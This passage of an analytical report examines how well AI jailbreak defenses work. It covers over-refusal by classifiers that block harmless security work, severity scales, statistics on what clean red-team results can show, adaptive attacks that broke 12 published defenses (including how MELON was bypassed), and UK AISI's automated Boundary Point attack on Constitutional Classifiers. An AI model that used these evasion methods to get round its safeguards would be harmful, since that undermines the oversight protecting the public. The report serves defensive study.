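The 99% figure shows that a classifier can recognize the technique, so Anthropic did fix it in that narrow sense. But the new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, much as Moussouris predicted in June, when she wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defense. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that people whose defensive work triggers the classifier now get a weaker model, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

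Even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and a stricter filter wrongly blocks one more in every 1,000:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 more harmless requests blocked each day

If the stricter filter also stops 10 more real attacks a day, it blocks 1,000 harmless requests for each of those attacks. Many people would accept that to prevent help with a biological weapon, but few would to prevent a model from finding a bug that free tools can also find.

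The blocked requests are also unlikely to be spread evenly among users. If 100,000 of the 10 million requests come from people fixing security bugs, and all of the additional false positives fall on them, the filter blocks one in ten of their requests, even though the average across all requests is one in 1,000. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model reduces the harm because these users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

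Developers face the same trade-off in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that scientists researching a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compounds that cause the disease. Anthropic wants to give more researchers access through better classifiers and programs for trusted users.

Developers may also become too cautious if they fear punishment. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security experts worry developers will remove abilities that defenders already rely on.

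### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is developing a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the draft combines four scores.

| Score | Low if | High if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
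| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were |

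The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic can raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example because a jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but it can't lower the level. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain stays at CJS-0, whatever its other scores, unless Anthropic raises it.

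Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

Discoverability can also change over time. If only a trusted researcher knows a technique, the developer probably has time to build and test a fix before attackers find it. Once someone posts the technique online, its score goes up even though it works as before, because anyone can copy it immediately, including people who could never have invented it. The fix then becomes more urgent.

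The scale mainly helps a developer decide which of the jailbreaks it already knows about to fix first. It works less well for a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret, which can be more dangerous than a public one. If a criminal group spent months developing a technique, a literal reading of the scale would give the technique a discoverability score of zero because of the specialist work involved, even though the group already has it. Anthropic could use its discretion to raise the level in such a case. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, and it promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is that severe.

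In the scale's terms, the two sides disagreed about how much capability the Amazon technique adds. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, the technique adds little or none and would probably be rated CJS-0. If it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, as the administration believed, its capability gain would be close to the maximum. Someone both sides trust would still have to run tests to find out which is true.

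*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and rate their severity. CNAS also uses four criteria, but one of them, "depth", has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. The government would then respond in proportion to the risk, from asking for a patch to requiring identity checks or cutting off public access.

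In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common standard for rating jailbreaks, similar to the CVSS system for scoring the severity of software vulnerabilities. Ratings are based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

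## What can red-teaming fail to find?

Red-teaming can't prove that a model has no jailbreaks left. Even if ten thousand attempts in a row fail, thousands could still succeed once the public starts using the model. Attackers also use kinds of prompts that the testers didn't try. In 2025, researchers broke all 12 published defenses they examined, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests.

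### What a clean result means

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to jailbreak a model, each with the same probability p of success. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean result would be very unlikely, so a clean result is evidence that p is low. The usual way to set an upper limit is to rule out any value of p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value for which

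(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n jailbreak attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. FAR.AI's upper limit of 0.3% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an example, since 3/1,000 is 0.3%.

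If 10,000 red-team attempts all fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million hostile attempts on the released model would produce 3,000 successes. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. To lower the limit to one expected success in 10 million attempts, the testers would need 30 million attempts without a success.

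A very rare weakness is much more likely to show up after release than in testing, because the public makes far more attempts. If one attempt in 10 million works, a test with 10,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of finding the weakness. Ten million attempts by the public have about a 63% chance.

The programmer Simon Willison describes a test of prompt injection on his blog. People made 6,000 attempts to trick an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 into leaking a secret, using emails that the agent would read, and nobody succeeded. By the rule of three, the success rate for attempts like these was probably below one in 2,000. Willison took the result as a sign that training has made such attacks much harder, but he still advises against using a model where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

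### Why the rule of three is too generous

The 3/n limit assumes that the testers notice every success. With judges like FAR.AI's, which missed 23.6% of successful attacks, the limit would rise to about 3.9/n.

The rule of three also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose 10,000 prompts are all rewordings of 20 techniques, and each technique either works or fails whatever the wording. The testers have then made only 20 independent attempts, and the rule gives an upper limit of 15% instead of 0.03%.

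An even bigger problem is that the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and attackers can look for a different kind. Attackers also learn from each failure, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first, and they can reuse whatever works. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, the success rate among people who copy it could be close to 100%, even though the model hasn't changed since it passed the test.

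### Twelve defenses against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defenses with methods adjusted to each one's design. They tested two of the defenses against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection.

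Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for example, reported 2% on a standard set of prompt injections. But researchers usually test such defenses on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search program that has little computing power and no information about the defense.

Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that proposed prompts, scored the results and revised the most promising candidates. Some experiments used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to write better prompts, while others used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the best earlier attempts. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit the scoring program instead of breaking the defense.

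| Type of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
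| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Attackers do better when they know how a defense works, as attacks on MELON show. MELON runs an agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarize. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the action was probably prompted by planted text rather than the user, so MELON flags it. An attack can get through if the planted text triggers the action only in the normal run. The automated search found such text by chance in 76% of cases. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it aimed for this effect directly and succeeded in 95%.

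The detectors failed because many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes about company policy, so a detector could not have caught them without also blocking a lot of harmless text. The defenses that relied on training had been trained on particular sets of attacks, and this did not protect against attacks that the team designed for them.

People did even better than the automated attackers. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and people in 100%.

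Contestants reached that 100% collectively, and most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded 11.1% of the time without the defense and 0.4% of the time with it. MELON therefore seems to have made attacks harder, although some still succeeded. These percentages are only a rough guide to a defense's strength. In the PromptGuard challenge, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the defense (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), perhaps because different people took part or because contestants had learned from earlier attempts.

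The study is strong evidence that a defense can pass a test on old attacks and still offer little protection against new ones. It is weaker evidence about deployed products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not measure how much extra effort each defense required of them. Some attackers could also see a detector's confidence score, which an ordinary customer can't. Most of the defenses came from research papers, and none of the tests included account bans. Still, the main lesson, that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken", applies to any system.

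### Constitutional Classifiers from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a longer public record of testing than most defenses. To build them, Anthropic writes a list of rules, called a constitution, about what content to allow or block. For instance, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then uses the rules to write thousands of examples, and Anthropic trains classifiers on them.

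The first major test was the bounty on a prototype, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people, fewer than half of whom took part, and estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six.

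One reported jailbreak did seem to succeed at first, but the researchers found that a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. They did not count this against the classifier, but an attacker benefits whichever part of the system fails. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the error.

Anthropic then tested a later version with 10,000 automated jailbreak prompts. Attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the classifiers and 86% without them. In February 2025, Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model.

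The four participants who passed every level, including the one with a universal jailbreak, did so in the last two days of the challenge. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would again have found no universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words, all of which were already known.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could repair a real product after the first report. The grader also made mistakes, refusing to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question, although Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome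 of only 0.26% of all submissions.

According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute later broke Constitutional Classifiers with an automated attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further testing by Anthropic's own researchers and describes two weaknesses that earlier tests had not fully exposed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The old system used separate classifiers for prompts and replies, so neither could check the two together. These disguises made the model less capable, but by varying amounts. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another cut it only to 49%.

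The team replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its prompt. They later built a two-stage version that uses less compute, in which a small classifier passes suspicious conversations to a larger one. Red-teamers tested each system with eight target questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

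| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the old system's, but two vulnerabilities are too few to be sure of an improvement. At the old rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about 21% of the time by chance. The two-stage result is more convincing, because at the old rate testers would have found five or fewer only about 5% of the time. But the researchers had changed the questions and the bounty by then, so the comparison is not exact.

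Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage system that gave as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result alone made the system look more secure than it was.

Anthropic's final version adds probes that read the model's internal activity. It flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the 2025 system. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

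The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks after 1,700 hours of testing without finding one. If they turned up at a constant rate per hour of work, that rate would be below 3/1,700, or about one every 570 hours. A crowd that spent 3,700 hours, as the public did in one week in 2025, could then still find six. It might well find none, because the 2025 crowd was attacking a weaker system and many of its members were probably less skilled than the bounty's testers. But 1,700 hours is little work compared with what the public can do after a release.

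### Jailbreaks that a test does not count

A test can also miss jailbreaks that it wasn't designed to find. When Anthropic launched its public challenge, Willison was disappointed that the earlier bounty's goal had been a single universal jailbreak. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the ten questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a long project needs help at almost every step, which is much the same reason OpenAI gives in cybersecurity. They add that a person without expertise could not tell which answers were wrong. The argument is weaker for a trained chemist who is missing only one step. The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreak, but they did extract some harmful information from the prototype.

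Claims about newer models also differ in scope. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That month, 0DIN counted 11 working jailbreaks of the model, down from 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Both statements can be true because 0DIN also counts jailbreaks that aren't universal. Its counts show progress between generations, although 0DIN sells a scanning tool and so benefits from attention to such findings. 0DIN treats 11 as a minimum because its testing stopped early, when Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

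After the US government's order, Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, and it called the technique behind the order "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026). Such a label is useful only if outsiders know how many requests the technique worked on and how detailed the answers were.

Secret jailbreaks are even harder to assess. Pliny the Liberator, a jailbreaker, published a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days of the model's release. 0DIN treats that jailbreak as the main cause of the government's order, although other accounts trace the order to Amazon's report. In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, and no developer seems to have publicly confirmed or refuted the claim. The claim is weak evidence that a universal jailbreak exists, because outsiders can't test a technique they haven't seen.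 A developer can't refute the claim just by finding no jailbreaks in its own tests, because its testers may never have tried that technique.

### Security theater and disclosure

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argued that red-teaming comes close to security theater when companies or governments present it as an answer to every risk. Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The paper accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but objected that the public often couldn't tell what a company had tested, how hard it had tried or what it had done about the results.

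One study examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. Some had a specific goal, such as investigating risks to national security, but more of them looked for "harmful" behavior in general. Searches with a broad goal were sometimes narrow. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The number of recorded attacks can therefore grow while harms that are harder to produce remain untested.

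In just three of the six cases, the organization published specific examples of the harmful behavior it had found. One release was a full dataset of 38,961 attacks, and the other two were selections. Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for organizations to answer, such as which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how much time and computing power the testers had, what counted as success, and who was responsible for fixing the problems.

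Developers have since become more open about some of this, as OpenAI was about the outside tests of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI's August update still left out what its continuous red-teaming had found, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the process works.

The main argument against disclosure is that it also informs attackers. He and Li showed that this risk is real when a coding agent rebuilt their attack from a short description. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers out of their paper for security reasons. UK AISI published only part of its work on an automated attack, withholding the attack text, the code and some details of the method. It also told Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing, which gave them time to develop specific countermeasures.

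A developer could answer most of the questions that Feffer and colleagues ask without revealing an attack. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of hours testers worked or the share of questions that counted as a success. A few answers could help an attacker, such as which dangerous subject received the least testing. A developer could give those to a government institute or another trusted tester and publish the rest. The risk of helping attackers therefore justifies withholding prompts and methods, but is a poor reason to withhold the scope of a test.

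Private reports can also go wrong if nobody outside the company can track them. *Anthropic* (2026), a December article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, covers a security researcher who says that a jailbreak still works and that the company does not answer emails about it. In July, the researcher and colleagues from the CERT group at the Software Engineering Institute had described several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. The complaint is one person's account in a small outlet. A dated public record of reports and repairs, even one without technical details, would make such claims much easier to check.

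### Models that nobody can recall

Weaknesses that red-teaming misses matter more in open-weight models, because developers can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. They can release a safer version, but people who want to exploit a weakness will keep the old one and can share it.

The developer may not learn that the weakness exists. It has no record of what people type into copies of the model on their own computers, so it can't collect new attacks from live traffic or ban the people who use them. An attacker can also make as many attempts as their hardware allows. If red-teamers made 10,000 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,300 attempts on average to get one success. A program on a private computer could make those attempts unattended, and there would be no account to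 ban.

Attackers who have a model's weights don't always need a jailbreak, because they can train the model further until it stops refusing. A red-team that only sends prompts to the finished model won't find this weakness, however many it sends. To estimate the risk, testers have to do this training themselves while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

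## Is the defender gaining ground?

The best-defended companies have made their models harder to jailbreak. Between two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time government experts needed to break the biology safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. But the experts still succeeded. Nobody seems to have published data showing whether developers find jailbreaks before attackers do. Some automated attacks have also become cheap to run, and the newest models could do more damage if jailbroken.

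### Three meanings of "ahead"

A developer could be ahead of attackers because no working jailbreak exists, because the developer finds each jailbreak before any attacker does, or because an attack takes more effort or money than it is worth.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

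Even a developer can't be sure that it finds each jailbreak before attackers do, because attackers who keep a technique secret don't reveal when they discovered it. The cost claim is easier to test, at least roughly, by estimating what an attack costs and what the attacker would gain from it.

OpenAI and Anthropic claim only to make attacks harder, not to find every jailbreak before attackers do. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". It also runs a round-the-clock rapid-response program to deal with new findings, so it evidently expects more jailbreaks to turn up after release. Anthropic doesn't expect full robustness either.

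### When finding a jailbreak first helps

Finding jailbreaks before attackers do helps only to the extent that attackers would have found the same ones, or others that the same fixes stop. If red-teamers find a jailbreak that meets neither condition, fixing it takes engineers' time, and may block some harmless requests, without preventing any attack.

Software security researchers have argued about this for more than 20 years. In 2004, Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared two choices open to a researcher who has just discovered a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a patch, and attackers exploit the flaw on computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. Call the cost of those attacks C_public. If the researcher stays silent, there is no cost unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p. The attacker then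 exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_private, before it becomes public anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

If the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 50%.

Rescorla assumed that every undiscovered flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. The chance of rediscovery is then no higher than the share of all flaws that anyone finds during the software's life:

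p ≤ flaws found / total flaws

For example, if a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them, p is at most 5%. Rescorla looked for a slowdown in discoveries, which would suggest that the supply of flaws was running out, but the data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods.

When a critic objected on a mailing list that people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the rate of rediscovery was an open question. A year later, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found signs that flaws in the OpenBSD operating system were running out. Ozment's later work with a larger data set showed that this decline started later and was slower than the 2005 paper estimated.

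By 2014, the security specialists Bruce Schneier and Dan Geer were asking whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces the number left for attackers if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. Geer suggested that the US government buy up vulnerabilities at ten times the going price and publish them, which would make sense only if flaws were sparse.

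In 2017, researchers at the think tank RAND estimated that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days, or secret flaws, after one year and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. At a constant 5.7% a year, the figure after 14 years would be about 56%, so the flaws that survived the early years may have been harder to find. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that zero-days and their exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

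Schneier, in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, quotes a study with much higher figures. It found that people independently discovered 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year, and that the rate for Android reached 20% within 90 days. The results may differ because the studies covered different flaws. RAND started from a private stockpile, whose owners probably had reasons to prefer flaws that others would miss.

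Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws last a long time and others rarely rediscover them, a government weighing in good faith whether to keep the flaws it knows about secret would rarely disclose them.

Jailbreaks of hosted models differ from software flaws in ways that help the defender. When someone reports a jailbreak confidentially and the developer repairs it, the repair protects every user at once, so most of C_public disappears. The developer instead has to weigh the expected harm from an attack against the downsides of the repair, including any new false positives. Secret jailbreaks may also stop working sooner than secret software flaws, because developers replace models and retrain classifiers within months.

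The value of each repair still depends on p, the chance that somebody else would have found the jailbreak within a year. If p were 5.7%, testers would have to fix about 18 jailbreaks to remove one that somebody else would have found in that time. But attackers usually start with public techniques, as testers do, so p is probably much higher for a simple jailbreak than for an original one. By removing the simple ones, a developer can make attackers work harder even if the supply never runs out.

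### Estimating how many jailbreaks remain

When two teams search independently, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by marking a first catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose team A finds 40 jailbreaks, team B finds 30, and 12 are the same. Team A has found 12 of B's 30, or 40%. If A found the same share of all jailbreaks, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. In general,

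estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds

Together the teams have found 58 different jailbreaks, so about 42 remain. If they had found only six in common, the estimated total would be 200. With no overlap, the formula gives no finite estimate.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. But both teams are likely to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Teams that specialize in different techniques overlap less, which makes the estimate too high.

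The estimate also depends on what counts as the same jailbreak. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and its expert found 385, both drawn from more than 100 million possible combinations. The two lists probably share few or no exact combinations, which would suggest an enormous total. Counting the underlying techniques instead would probably show a lot of overlap and give a much smaller total.

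No developer or testing organization appears to have published this kind of overlap for jailbreaks. OpenAI could probably calculate it for GPT-5.6, because four private organizations and UK AISI all tested that model before its launch. OpenAI reports that it fixed everything the private organizations found, but it doesn't report how many of those jailbreaks UK AISI also found. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, which suggests that the other testers were far from finding them all. However, the other testers may have already found some of these, and OpenAI may not have fixed them yet.

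Bounty programs are another possible source, since they usually have to check whether a new report duplicates an old one. A developer could publish the number of duplicates without revealing any technique. A rising share of duplicates would suggest that testers were running out of jailbreaks they could find, although they might still be missing ones that need a different approach.

### How long jailbreaks stay open

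Even if new jailbreaks keep appearing, a developer can shorten the time attackers have to use them. A simple model with hypothetical numbers illustrates how much this could help.

Suppose attackers discover four new jailbreaks a month at random times, and each works for ten days before the developer blocks it. The average number open at any moment is the rate of discovery multiplied by the time each stays open:

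4 per month × 10/30 of a month ≈ 1.3

If the discoveries are independent, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none is open is e^(−1.33), or about 26%.

| Days each jailbreak stays open | Average number open | Share of the time with none open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 88% |

Halving the repair time from ten days to five nearly doubles the time with no open jailbreak. Halving the number of new jailbreaks would have the same effect. To have no open jailbreak 95% of the time, the developer would have to block each new one within about nine hours.

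The ten days start when an attacker discovers the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer learns of it. Suppose three of the four monthly jailbreaks stay open for ten days, but an attacker keeps the fourth secret for 100 days. The average rises to 32.5 days, about 4.3 jailbreaks are open at a time, and the share of time with none open falls to about 1%. In this case, repairing reported jailbreaks faster barely helps, and the developer would do better to search its traffic for signs of the secret one.

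The model assumes all jailbreaks are equally dangerous and leaves out fixes that block several at once. It also counts a jailbreak as open if at least one attacker has it, so there can be open jailbreaks even when most would-be attackers have none.

### How much expert time it takes

The best-known evidence of progress is UK AISI's comparison of two leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer searched each model for a universal jailbreak that would get answers about biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

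One would expect this if the later model's developer had removed the simple jailbreaks. But the comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended subjects, and seven hours is still less than a working day for a serious attacker.

Progress elsewhere was much slower. In a talk that month, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said that models took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also said that the latest models from some developers took about 30 minutes to break, while those from others took about five hours.

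More recent tests have focused on cybersecurity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The model was probably GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak that got forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent in longer tasks.

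Two months later, the institute's testers often broke GPT-5.6 within hours as well, though they had access that no ordinary attacker has. The figures are too imprecise to show whether GPT-5.6 was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests the model failed to refuse fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

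OpenAI also tested Astra against multi-turn attackers that were kept out of training and differed considerably from those used in it. Astra improved against these too, which is better evidence that its resistance will carry over to new attacks. But OpenAI chose all the attackers, and its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost some resistance to jailbreaks. UK AISI does not appear to have published how long experts took to jailbreak either model, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

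### Cheaper automated attacks

Expert time is a less useful measure when a program can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210. The institute believes this was the first fully automated attack to beat Anthropic's system.

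An attacker normally learns only whether a classifier like these has blocked a message. If it blocks every version of a prompt, the attacker can't tell which version came closest to getting through. The institute's program solved this by also testing easier versions of the harmful request to find those near the classifier's boundary, where a small improvement in the attack could change the result from blocked to allowed.

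The resulting jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that the program had not used in its search. Against Constitutional Classifiers, answers averaged 25.5% for technical detail, or 68% after the researchers improved how they asked. The average for GPT-5 was 75.6%.

The query costs don't include most of the work. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The attack also needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. At least in the OpenAI test, the accounts were exempt from bans. If a classifier blocked half of 660,000 queries and the developer banned each account after 100 blocked messages, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts.

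The institute therefore recommends monitoring traffic as a whole instead of judging each message separately. It warns that better classifiers alone may not stop the method, because the method is a general way of searching for attacks. Once someone has written such a program, running it again takes little effort, so the difficulty of a later attack depends mainly on how quickly the developer notices the search.

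### What a successful attack is worth

A developer can make jailbreaks more expensive and still lose ground if their value to attackers rises faster. Suppose a jailbreak costs $1,000 and would earn a criminal $800, so it isn't worth attempting. A later model has better safeguards, which raise the cost to $5,000, but it is also more capable, so a successful jailbreak would earn $8,000 and is now profitable.

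OpenAI's models became much better at hacking between July and September 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws in well-protected software but could not turn them into a complete attack without human help. By September, OpenAI had found that Astra could build a chain of exploits that took over a browser and ran commands on the host computer. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during a benchmark test. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity.

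Those results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, and a jailbreak might not unlock all of that ability. Still, a successful jailbreak of Astra could plausibly be worth far more to an attacker than one of GPT-5.6. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the potential harm has grown, so it's hard to say whether a nearly fivefold drop in failures to refuse makes up for it. Money is also a poor measure of a jailbreak's value to attackers who want to kill people rather than make a profit.

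### The weakest capable model

An attacker who can't break one model can try another. The cost of an attack is therefore the lowest cost among all the models capable of the task:

attacker's cost = min(cost of breaking model 1, cost of breaking model 2, …)

By FAR.AI's estimates, random search could break Grok 4.5 in chemistry for about $102 but would cost at least $14,200 against Claude Fable 5. If both models can help with a particular attack, making Claude ten times harder to break doesn't change the attacker's cheapest option. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that trying several models gives security staff more chances to notice an attacker.

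Strong safeguards matter most when only the best-defended models have an ability, but other models soon acquire it. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. FAR.AI's testers had jailbroken the April version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 15 minutes with an old public prompt.

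Instead of jailbreaking a well-defended model, an attacker can wait and get much of the same help from a poorly defended one. That delay gives society what UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers can't easily use it. For example, software companies could use the well-defended model to find and fix their vulnerabilities before an equally capable open-weight model appears.

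Open-weight developers may be able to lengthen this period by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that a jailbreak can extract less of it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the protection.

### The case for optimism and the case for doubt

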